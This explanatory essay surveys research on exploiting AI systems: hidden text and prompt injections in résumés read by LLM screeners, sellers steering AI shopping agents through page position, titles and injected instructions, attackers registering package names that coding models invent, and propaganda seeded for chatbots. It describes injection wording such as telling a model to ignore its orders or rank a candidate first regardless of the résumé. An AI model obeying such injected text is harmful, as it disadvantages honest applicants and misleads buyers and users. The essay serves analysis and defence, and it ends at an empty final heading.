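Hidden text is easier to count than opportunistic editing. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for it in résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Their program first looked for text that was tiny, nearly the color of the background or otherwise almost invisible. GPT-5 then judged whether each suspicious passage was an attempt to manipulate a screener or a formatting accident.

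The program flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés. It flagged 993 of the 83,277 in hireEZ's applicant-matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 of the 113,405 in several employers' applicant-tracking systems (0.91%). A hand check suggested that about one flag in seven was a false alarm, though the program also missed some cases that a slower method caught.

Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. Lists of skills were the most common kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills land in the fields that the software compares with the job, while a bare command such as "Hire Me" may disappear during parsing. Applicants may also favor data injection because many of them learned it when screeners only searched for keywords. The tracking-system data contain hidden skills and experience from as early as 2019, when hardly any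 employer could have been screening with a language model.

About 60% of the instructions combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its orders and then praising the candidate. None were the computer-generated strings that researchers build by testing text against a model, which makes sense because applicants can't test their text on the real screener. Applicants with different levels of education and in different industries used these instructions. In the matching product, the rate was 1.26% among people with master's degrees and 1.07% among those with bachelor's degrees. The technology industry had the most cases, mainly because it had the most applicants.

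The data don't show whether any of these people got an interview because of the hidden text. Some may not have known it was there. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, points out that applicants may use templates that already contain hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the study).

### Why other counts are higher

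Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained tricks, which agrees with hireEZ's data. ManpowerGroup, however, told reporters that it detected hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Max Leaming, who leads ManpowerGroup's data science, told Dodds (2025, *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*) that the 10% applied only to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits.

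The firms may also count different things, since hidden text can be left over from a template and ManpowerGroup's figure may include such accidents. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the first, purely visual check flagged only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés. ManpowerGroup may have a different mix of applicants or send the more doubtful files to Sophie, but its published figures don't show which.

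In Greenhouse's survey, a far higher share of job seekers, 41%, said they had used prompt injection or hidden text. This is a share of people, not résumés, so it includes anyone who tried the trick even once. Still, if these people apply about as often as everyone else, they would have to hide text in only one application in 40 to match the 1% of résumés in which Greenhouse found it. Detectors could miss some cases, but a hand check of 100 résumés that hireEZ's two detectors had passed found no hidden text. It seems more likely that many respondents had only experimented with the trick or thought the question meant any use of AI prompts.

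### What could explain the rise and fall

The tracking-system data cover six and a half years. The program flagged 0.6–0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023, then about 1.2% in both halves of 2024. By the second half of 2025 the rate had fallen to 0.67%, back in its old range, although the paper's abstract says the practice has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years.

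If the résumés were spread evenly over the period, each half-year would have about 8,700, enough to make a swing of this size unlikely to be chance. A change in which employers supplied the résumés could still have caused it. That explanation is less likely for the fall, because the separate matching product also shows a fall, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The matching product's data start too late to check the rise.

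Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because the public became more aware of prompt injection. They cite a widely publicized attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and a security organization's decision to rank prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on language models. But the rate didn't change during 2023, so awareness would have had to take about a year to affect résumés. The explanation also fits poorly with what applicants hid. Only 4.3% of the flagged tracking-system résumés, about 45 files over the whole period, contained hidden instructions. If the data were spread evenly over time, 2024 had nearly 90 more flagged résumés than the earlier rate would have produced. Hidden instructions could explain only about half of that increase, even if all of them dated from 2024.

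A revival of the old keyword trick fits better. In December 2024 Fortune reported that applicants were using white text again to try to get past AI-driven screening. People who had heard that a machine would read their résumé may have gone back to hiding keywords without knowing about prompt injection. Addressing the chatbot directly became popular in 2025, according to The Star, and by then the overall rate was falling. The more recent matching data has a higher share of instructions, 9.5%, which is consistent with that timing, but the two datasets also cover different applicants.

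The researchers suspect the decline happened because applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. Natalie Park, a recruiter at Commercetools, finds hidden text in a résumé almost every week and rejects the candidate. But other recruiters are more forgiving, and more than half of the survey respondents who hadn't hidden text said they were considering it.

The estimated number of injected résumés in the matching product also kept rising, with Kingery reporting a sevenfold increase from July 2024 to November 2025. Since the rate fell by about a third over those months, the total number of résumés must have grown roughly tenfold. The increase therefore came from the product's growth rather than from a larger share of résumés containing hidden text. This growth also weakens the case that caution explains the falling rate. A product growing that fast takes on many new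 employers and applicants, and the rate could fall because the newcomers hid text less often, even if no one gave up the trick.

AI tools could have lowered the rate too. They let people send far more applications, most of them without hidden text. They also give applicants less reason to hide keywords, because a chatbot will work the advertisement's terms into the visible text. An applicant who switches from white text to open rewriting is no longer counted in these statistics but may still be exploiting the same preference for résumés that repeat the advertisement's wording. Researchers would have to follow the same applicants over time to tell whether they had switched methods or become more cautious.

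### What one sentence can gain

Applicants and recruiters disagree about whether hidden instructions work. One recent graduate told The New York Times, in a report The Star reprinted, that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. This is one person's recollection, and people whose trick failed have less reason to tell their story. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been "okay" two years earlier and were now very slim. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* also say that the trick fails, though firms that sell screening have an obvious interest in saying so.

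Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ran a controlled test in which they gave a model an advertisement for an IT support job and asked it to rank ten synthetic résumés, each with five years of experience. They then added one of two sentences to a single résumé, neither of which mentioned any new qualification. The descriptive sentence called the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The instructive sentence told the model to classify the candidate as superior to all the others regardless of the résumé.

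With DeepSeek-V3.2, the descriptive sentence raised a résumé by an average of 4.2 places and the instruction by 4.1. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because a résumé among ten equals starts at an average rank of 5.5. GPT-4o-mini was harder to influence, with average gains of 0.6 places for the description and 2.4 for the instruction.

The researchers also tested mixed pools, in which half of the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. They conclude that differences in quality weaken injection on average. Their results support this for GPT-4o-mini with both sentences and for DeepSeek with the description. But the instruction worked as well as before on DeepSeek, where it raised less experienced candidates by 6.5 places and more experienced ones by 2.0, or 4.2 on average. If DeepSeek otherwise ranked everyone by experience, the largest possible average gain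 would be seven places for the less experienced group and two for the more experienced group. The instruction therefore put almost any candidate at or near the top.

The experiment left out the parser, the keyword filter and the recruiter, any of which could stop the trick. It also covered only one job and two models, neither among today's strongest. It shows that some models will change a candidate's ranking for no good reason, but not how often this happens in real hiring.

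### Why saturation is not repair

Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more and more of the ten résumés. With DeepSeek, the average gain shrank steadily and approached zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. The gain from the instruction followed the same pattern on GPT-4o-mini. This pattern is called saturation, in which a trick helps each user less as more rivals use it.

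The gain disappeared because ranks are zero-sum. Ten candidates always occupy places 1 to 10, so one can move up only if others move down. When all ten inject text, their average gain must be zero, however strongly the model responds to it. The models had not become resistant, since the researchers used the same ones throughout and nobody had repaired them.

A simple case shows how much of the decline follows from this alone. Suppose *N* applicants are equally good, *k* of them inject, and the model always puts those *k* above the rest. The injectors then fill places 1 to *k*. Their average gain is (*N* − *k*)/2 places, and everyone else loses *k*/2 places on average. In a pool of ten, this gives:

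| Applicants who inject | Average gain for each injector | Average loss for each other applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places |
| 9 | 0.5 places | 4.5 places |
| 10 | 0 places | none left |

As more applicants inject, each injector's gain falls toward zero, even though this imaginary model responds to every injection. The loss to each honest applicant grows. With eight injectors, the trick looks nearly worthless to those who use it, but the two applicants who don't use it drop four places each. They have a strong reason to inject as well, just to get back to where they would have been. If most people gave up the trick, it would become worthwhile again for the few who kept using it.

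The weakness can be less likely to get fixed when every applicant injects prompts. The screener may then rank people much as it would have if nobody had, so the employer sees no strange hires and has little reason to look for a problem. The employer is more likely to notice if the screener passes everyone above a fixed score instead of ranking them, because then all the applicants who inject prompts can pass, and recruiters have to read many unsuitable résumés.

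If the 1% figure is roughly right, hidden text is so rare that an applicant who uses it in a pool of ten would compete with at least one other user only about 9% of the time. Competition between users therefore can't explain why the rate fell in 2025. Open rewriting is much more common, with three in four job seekers polishing their applications with AI. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, told Paoli that AI-tailored applications sound so similar that employers can't tell candidates apart. Using a chatbot may no longer make an applicant stand out, but a screener that scores AI-written summaries higher can still put the quarter who write their own at a disadvantage.

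## How sellers can steer AI shopping agents

An AI shopping agent takes a short request, such as "find me a good office lamp", and carries out most or all of the purchase. It searches a shop, reads the listings, picks one and puts it in the cart. Many of these agents run on models that anyone can use, so a seller can test versions of a page on the same model hundreds of times and see which changes affect its choice. Job applicants can rarely test a résumé on an employer's system in this way.

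Some shopping agents look at a screenshot of the shop's page. Others receive a numbered list with each product's title, price, average rating and number of reviews, plus any labels such as "Sponsored" (the seller paid for the placement) or "Overall Pick" (the shop endorses the product). Sellers write the titles and descriptions, supply the pictures and set the prices. The shop orders the products and chooses which to endorse, though sellers can buy a better position by advertising.

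Agents still complete only "a sliver of transactions", according to the State of AI Report's *agentic commerce*, though it cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI influenced $262 billion of online holiday sales, about 20% of the world total. The main experiments on how agents choose are simulations that use real models but mock shops. Nobody pays for anything, and researchers or other models play the sellers. These experiments can show what changes an agent's choice, but not how many real sellers exploit this or how much they earn from it.

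### A mock shop with eight products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They copied real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They gave the agent a screenshot and told it to choose something that would suit a typical person.

For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, randomly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added tags for advertising, endorsement and low stock. Because they assigned positions and tags at random, they could separate the effects of position and tags from the product's own appeal.

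They then fitted a conditional logit model, which economists use to analyze choices among several options. It gives each product *j* a score and turns the scores into chances of selection:

V(j) = row + column + tags + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + θ(j)

P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(8))]

Here θ(j) is the product's own appeal, and the other terms measure how strongly the agent responds to each feature. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to the score and the first column adds 1.122. The second and third columns have almost no effect (0.019 and −0.013), and the bottom row and fourth column count as zero.

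If all eight products are identical, only position affects the result. The top-left product then has a weight of exp(1.045 + 1.122), or about 8.7, and the eight weights add up to about 23.4. GPT-4.1 would therefore choose the top-left product about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% if position made no difference. The same calculation for the other two models gives quite different patterns:

| Model | Top-left corner | Best position | Worst position |
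|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models favored the top row, but a seller who got the top-left corner would triple its sales through GPT-4.1 and gain nothing through the other two.

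The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for today's agents. These models are from 2025, and the coefficients come from the October 2025 version of the paper, which Allouah and colleagues revised that December. In a later poster on the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro, and again report position effects that differ between models.

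An "Overall Pick" tag would also raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% on Claude, 20% on GPT-4.1 and 43% on Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag would lower the same 10% chance to between 8% and 9%. Advertising can still help, because it also buys a better position. If an ad moves a product from the bottom row to the top of the same column, the coefficients imply that its chance rises from 10% to about 25% on Claude and 20% on GPT-4.1, but only to 11% on Gemini.

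The researchers also calculated from these effects that a seller moving from the bottom row to the top could charge 113% more on Claude, 91% more on GPT-4.1 and 17% more on Gemini without losing sales. The Claude and GPT-4.1 figures are shaky because the experiment rarely changed a price by close to a factor of two.

### What a new title can gain

Sellers control their products' titles more directly than their positions on the page. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and recorded how often each agent chose it in 200 trials. They then gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it to suggest a better title without inventing features. Finally, they repeated the trials with the new title and the same product arrangements.

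One round of editing significantly raised the product's market share in about a quarter of the 24 combinations of category and agent. The average gain, including combinations with no clear effect, was 2.7 percentage points on Claude, 5.6 on GPT-4.1 and 4.8 on Gemini. The largest gains exceeded 20 points. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so most of the significant gains are probably real.

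The clearest case is a desk pad made by Aothia. Its original title was a long string of near-synonyms with "Non-Slip", "PU Leather" and "Waterproof" scattered through it. The new title began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". It added no information except "Large", which a reader could infer from the dimensions. Yet the product's share rose by 21.8 points on GPT-4.1, 5.3 on Claude and a statistically insignificant 2.0 on Gemini.

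Much of what worked in the E-GEO experiments was competent product writing that helps buyers, as a clearer title does. But listing the features of the lamp or desk pad in a different order doesn't improve the product. When a rewording shifts a fifth of one agent's purchases and barely affects another's, at least one of the agents is responding to something other than the product's merits. A filter for false claims wouldn't catch this kind of rewording, because everything in it is true.

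In the experiment, only one seller could edit its title. The gain would probably shrink if the other seven sellers edited theirs too, as with résumé tricks.

Sellers can also influence agents with pictures. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude from consumer-choice experiments that agents are "strongly biased choosers", even though they lack the mental limitations that help explain human biases. The project's website describes a follow-up in which an image-editing model repeatedly proposed plausible changes to pictures. The edited images consistently shifted the choices of models that can read images. They also shifted people's choices, so a shop would still face the problem if it went back to human buyers.

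### Instructions and reasoning effort

Allouah and colleagues tried the obvious defense of telling the agents to ignore position. The position effects on Claude and GPT-4.1 did not change significantly. On Gemini, the coefficient for the top row fell from 0.66 to 0.42, but the preference for the third column over the fourth grew from 0.09 to 0.30.

The agents could follow instructions about what to value. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to prioritize price, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 165%, compared with about 18% without that instruction. The advantage of an "Overall Pick" tag largely disappeared, but a product's position still had some effect. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain list of product data with no images. GPT-4.1 and Claude favored the first item, and Gemini favored the third.

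Having models reason more may help where instructions don't. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, varied how much the models reasoned, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. They separated two decisions that the mock shop had combined: which listings to inspect and which product to choose.

The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, though the effect was smaller. But they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, which the human data didn't show. Position affected their choices mainly at low reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the disadvantage of middle listings for every model that had shown it.

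This fits with the large position effects in the mock shop, because Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models and turned reasoning off where they could. They did so because online shoppers won't wait long for an answer. A company that cuts reasoning for the same reason, or to save money, may make its agent easier to exploit without changing the underlying model.

Simulations that assume a fixed bias don't capture this. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), for example, gives its simulated agents position effects totaling 1.30, while quality and price together vary their scores by only about 0.15. Its agents are therefore built to choose mostly by position. The simulation can show what might follow from a bias that large, but it provides no independent evidence that real agents have one.

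### When sellers have agents too

A seller's own agent can answer questions and make offers, which gives it more ways to influence the buyer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulates such a market for restaurants and building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. A purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer's benefit is the value of having the request met minus the price.

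The researchers compared honest business descriptions with five forms of manipulation: fake credentials (such as a mention in the Michelin guide), invented popularity, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two strengths of instruction injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two smaller models.

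All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to deceive, did so every time in some conditions. The paper's summary puts the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but in the contractor market GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

An agent that accepts the first offer without waiting for others can't find out whether a later one is better, so businesses may gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell. This doesn't hurt the buyer when the offers are equally good. A fast reply breaks no rule and contains nothing false, so moderators have no reason to remove it.

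The habit may also explain why giving agents more options made their customers worse off. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total benefit to customers in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

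Position in the search results hardly affected the stronger models' choices in this market. When three identical businesses differed only in list position, GPT-4.1 chose among them almost evenly, although it had strongly favored the top-left corner in the mock shop. The list here was shorter, and the agent could talk to businesses before deciding. The order of replies may have influenced its choices instead, as the order of listings did in the mock shop. A quirk that a seller can exploit in one kind of shop may not work in another, even when the same model is buying.

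### When an update moves the quirk

A quirk can also change when the developer releases a new version. Allouah and colleagues began with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google replaced during their study. The preview slightly favored the bottom row (the coefficient for the top row was −0.071), while the new version favored the top row (+0.586). With identical products, the top row's share of choices would rise from 48% to 64%.

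Sales also changed, although the products and their listings stayed the same. A different brand of office lamp became the most frequently chosen, and a Kenmore washing machine lost about 26 percentage points of market share. Gemini's preference for the top row grew between early August and late September 2025, even without a new version. Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over those weeks.

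This instability reduces what a seller can sensibly spend on finding a quirk. Suppose a trick earns $1,000 a month, and each month an update has a chance *h* of ending it. On average, the trick lasts 1/*h* months and earns $1,000/*h*. That is $20,000 if *h* is 5% but only $4,000 if *h* is 25%, so a search that costs $10,000 would be profitable in the first case and lose money in the second.

Model updates matter much less to a seller who can have a model write ten titles and test them overnight, because the seller can repeat the process after each update. Instability therefore discourages careful study of one model's peculiarities more than it discourages routine trial and error. It also makes it safer for sellers to focus on features that every model favors. An extra 0.1 in average rating would have raised a 10% chance of selection to between 15% and 20% on all three models, whether it came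 from a better product or from fake reviews.

The update ended Gemini's preference for the bottom row but made its position bias worse overall. A corrected agent would choose equally often among identical products, wherever they appeared. The coefficients imply that the preview would choose a product in its best position about twice as often as in its worst, and that the new version would do so about four times as often. Sellers at the bottom of the page lost their small advantage, but sellers at the top gained a larger one, which a test for the old preference alone would have missed.

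Updates can also fix one weakness and worsen another. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose the cheaper one 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5% of the time. But when the only difference was that one listing's rating was 0.1 higher, the failure rate rose from 6.7% with Sonnet 3.7 to 28.7% with Sonnet 4. The improvement on price may have been a by-product of general progress rather than a response to anyone's complaint or trick.

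Accidental changes like these make it harder to tell whether exploitation led to a repair. If a trick stops working after sellers have used it heavily, the developer may have noticed and fixed the cause, or may have trained a new model for other reasons without knowing about the trick. If the change was accidental, the quirk could return in a later version, so sellers have good reason to retry old tricks after each release.

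## Which weaknesses exploiters look for and which they leave alone

Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A university could therefore count books when it predicts which applicants will succeed, and parents who heard about this could buy many books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Strategic Classification* to introduce a two-player game. A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change the features it uses.

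Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by getting in. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the cost of changing one's features from *x* to *y*. The person finds the accepted *y* with the lowest cost and changes to it only if *c*(*x*, *y*) < 2. If each book costs 0.01 on this scale, a family that the rule would otherwise reject will buy up to 199 books to get in, but not 200.

The players in this game know the rule from the start. Nobody publishes the rule by which a language model ranks lamps or résumés, and even its developer doesn't fully know it, so an exploiter first has to find a quirk. Looking for one is worthwhile when

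*n* × *p* × *g* > *S* + *n* × (*u* + *r* × *F*)

where *n* is the number of times the exploiter will use the trick, *p* the chance that a use works and *g* the gain when it does. On the other side, *S* is the cost of the search, *u* the cost of each use, *r* the chance of punishment for a use and *F* the cost of that punishment. If a search can fail, *S* is the expected cost of searching until something turns up.

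Suppose a résumé-writing business earns a $30 bonus whenever a client gets an interview. Finding a trick that works on a certain screener would cost $10,000. The trick costs $1 to add to a résumé and gets an interview for one client in ten who would otherwise have missed out. There is a 1% chance that the employer spots the trick and the business has to pay the client $50. On average, each use earns $3 − $1 − $0.50 = $1.50.

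If one firm runs the screener and 50 clients a year apply there, the trick earns $75 a year, and the search would take 133 years to pay for itself. If a thousand firms run it and each gets 50 such applications, the trick earns $75,000 in the first year, though the quirk and the harm per use are the same.

Using a trick at more firms only spreads out the cost of finding it, though. If employers caught 5% of uses, each use would lose 50 cents on average, and no number of firms would make the trick worthwhile. The gain also shrinks as rivals take up the trick. Someone who copies a trick from a video spends almost nothing on finding it, which helps explain why applicants hide text in résumés without testing it.

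The inequality does not include harm to other people, so a fault in one hospital's scheduling software could do more damage than a quirk in a thousand résumé screeners and still not be worth an exploiter's time.

### What makes a quirk worth finding

People can almost never exploit a weakness unless they control the input that triggers it. A seller can reword a title and an applicant can rewrite a summary, but they can't honestly change the year a company was founded or the year they were born.

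The gain also has to go to the exploiter, since *g* counts only what the exploiter keeps. If someone finds a way to make a tax assistant save each of its ten million users $1, the users gain $10 million in total, but the discoverer gains only $1 unless there is a way to charge the others.

The exploiter also has to be able to see results, which is much easier for sellers than for job applicants. Suppose a trick raises the chance of an interview from 8% to 10%. Confirming this by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect) takes about 3,200 applications with the trick and 3,200 without it. No single job seeker will send that many, though a business with thousands of clients might.

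Finally, the quirk has to last long enough to repay the search, since a model update that ends it cuts *n*.

### Package names that models make up

Coding assistants have a weakness that seems to meet all these conditions. Programmers build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register a harmful package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. Registration is free and requires only an email address, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

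Attackers can also find out which invented package names to pick. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that they could watch the output of popular models at scale and collect the names that come up most often. Spracklen and colleagues had already done this for research. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) recounts that they generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

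Churilov put the same questions to five newer models from four companies in April 2026. They invented package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, and the lowest rate matched the lowest in the 2024 study. He counted 2,282 different invented names, and each of the five models produced the same 104 of them. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but, by his figures, about 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. An attacker who registered only these shared names would reach users of every model tested. Churilov estimates that a search like his would cost about $1,160, or roughly 50 cents per name.

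Only 25 of the 2,282 names had an owner about six months later, although the reasoning above suggests that attackers would rush to register them. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty reservation, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. His data do not show that the malware's author got the name from a language model, or that anyone installed the package because a model had recommended it.

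Churilov got a further test by accident, when his list of shared names was publicly accessible from the end of April until November. Anyone who found the list could take names from it without having to search for them. In his main comparison, 0 of 87 names on the list gained an owner, compared with 2 of 101 similar names that had stayed private. With groups this small, he could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more, so the result rules out a large increase but not a modest one. It is also unclear how many attackers saw the list.

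Churilov still considers the attack economically viable, because one popular invented name could bring a steady stream of installations. That may be right, but he measured how often models invent names in answer to test questions, not how often real programmers install them. If only a few programmers a year install a given package, *n* is small even though everything else is cheap. The registries also block some names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the more than one hundred PyPI names on his earlier list.

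He did find at least 23 package names that the models suggest and that attackers had previously used for malware. But those packages once existed, so the models may have picked up the names from old web pages rather than invented them. The attackers may also have chosen the names for reasons unrelated to the models, such as their similarity to the name of a popular package.

### Published software flaws that nobody attacks

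Attackers also leave most known software flaws alone. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) quotes an estimate that attacks have been observed on only 2% of published vulnerabilities, which would be about 4,500 of the 226,000 on the main public list in March 2024. Every flaw on that list has already been found and described, so the difficulty of finding them can't be what protects the other 98%. An attacker still has to write working code, find a victim who runs the software, and gain something from breaking in.

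The 2% is a lower bound, because attackers try to avoid detection. It is also more than two years old, and the share could have risen if AI has since made attack code easier to write. The figure also doesn't carry over directly to AI models. Adding a sentence to a product page takes much less skill than attacking a server, so people probably use a larger share of the tricks they know about.

The finding that severity is a poor guide to what attackers choose does carry over. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. The current version covers the next 30 days. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) reports that EPSS picks out the flaws attackers go on to use much better than CVSS, the standard severity score, does. This is more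 telling because CVSS already accounts for how easily an attacker could reach and use a flaw, as *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) explains. However, part of EPSS's advantage comes from reports of what attackers are currently doing, which a severity score doesn't use.

### Political gain and the Pravda network

Some exploiters want influence rather than money, and they may go after quirks that no seller would bother with. The best-known suspects are the operators of the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes research on the network by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, had found the sites so unfriendly to human readers that it suspected they were meant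 for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories online so that language models will repeat them.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed.

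Of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to questions that Alyukov and colleagues wrote to match obscure Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the chatbots ran into data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially, but this evidence doesn't separate the two explanations as well as they suggest. A sensible propagandist would aim for data voids, as Germain did with competitive hot-dog eating. We would therefore expect to find the network's stories only on obscure topics if it had succeeded in manipulating the models on a small scale, and also if nobody had deliberately manipulated them. The results are better evidence that ordinary users would seldom have met these stories, at least in English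 in April 2025.

Measured failure rates depend heavily on what researchers ask. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested models on claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and have little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated such claims in about 70% of their answers, though many of those answers included a warning or a rebuttal. By GDI's figures, Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers and Claude in about 20%. GDI chose these questions because they were hard, so the rates can't show how often users get a false answer.

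Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election for *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations. Most of the rest were open Russian state media and institutions. These appeared most often on well-documented topics, which doesn't fit the explanation that assistants cite them in data voids, where few other sources exist. The share of answers citing hostile-state sources also didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants retrieve sources in Russian. Earlier, Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found sources attributed to the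 Russian state in almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine.

These studies suggest that the assistants have a weakness that helps the Kremlin, and that the covert network contributes little to it. Estimates of the total exposure are much less certain. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that there are at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. It multiplies survey results, population figures, Google search data and other estimates, so an error in any of them changes the total in proportion.

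There is better evidence that people are trying. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan that Russian influence operators called Project 2026. According to the article's Spanish version, *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA* in Diario Financiero, the 73 leaked files come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. One document claims 200,000 web pages for a project aimed at Germany and sets monthly targets of 100 edited articles and six AI platforms to "train".

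The targets measure activity, not whether people's minds or even the chatbots' answers change. A contractor whose client pays for activity can profit from a trick that doesn't work, and Alyukov and colleagues note that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. In the inequality above, the contractor's *g* is then a fee and *p* is close to 1, whatever the chatbots say. Political clients can therefore fund a search that no merchant would, such as one for questions about a single Ukrainian village, but the search may be poor because nobody's income depends on the result.

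### Faults that pay nobody

A fault attracts exploiters only if they can do something to profit from it, and many faults don't meet this condition. For example, a résumé parser that loses the second column of a two-column page will reject good applicants. Rival applicants gain from these rejections but can't cause them, because they don't control the other person's file.

Losses spread thinly over many people also draw little attention. If a shopping agent makes each of ten million buyers overpay by 50 cents, they lose $5 million between them, but no buyer would spend an hour looking into 50 cents. Sellers who benefit might investigate if they can increase the overpayment, but if it goes to whoever happens to sell the product, they have no reason to study it.

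Biases against traits people can't change can be the most harmful faults of this kind. If a screener marks down applicants who are over 55 or have degrees from a particular country, they can't change those facts, and omitting them may leave a suspicious gap. Where people can change the input, doing so may be harder for some groups. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) builds this difference into a version of Hardt and colleagues' game, comparing it with test preparation, which some income and racial groups can get more easily than others. The people a bias hurts most may therefore be the least able to work around it.

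### When the people harmed hide the bias

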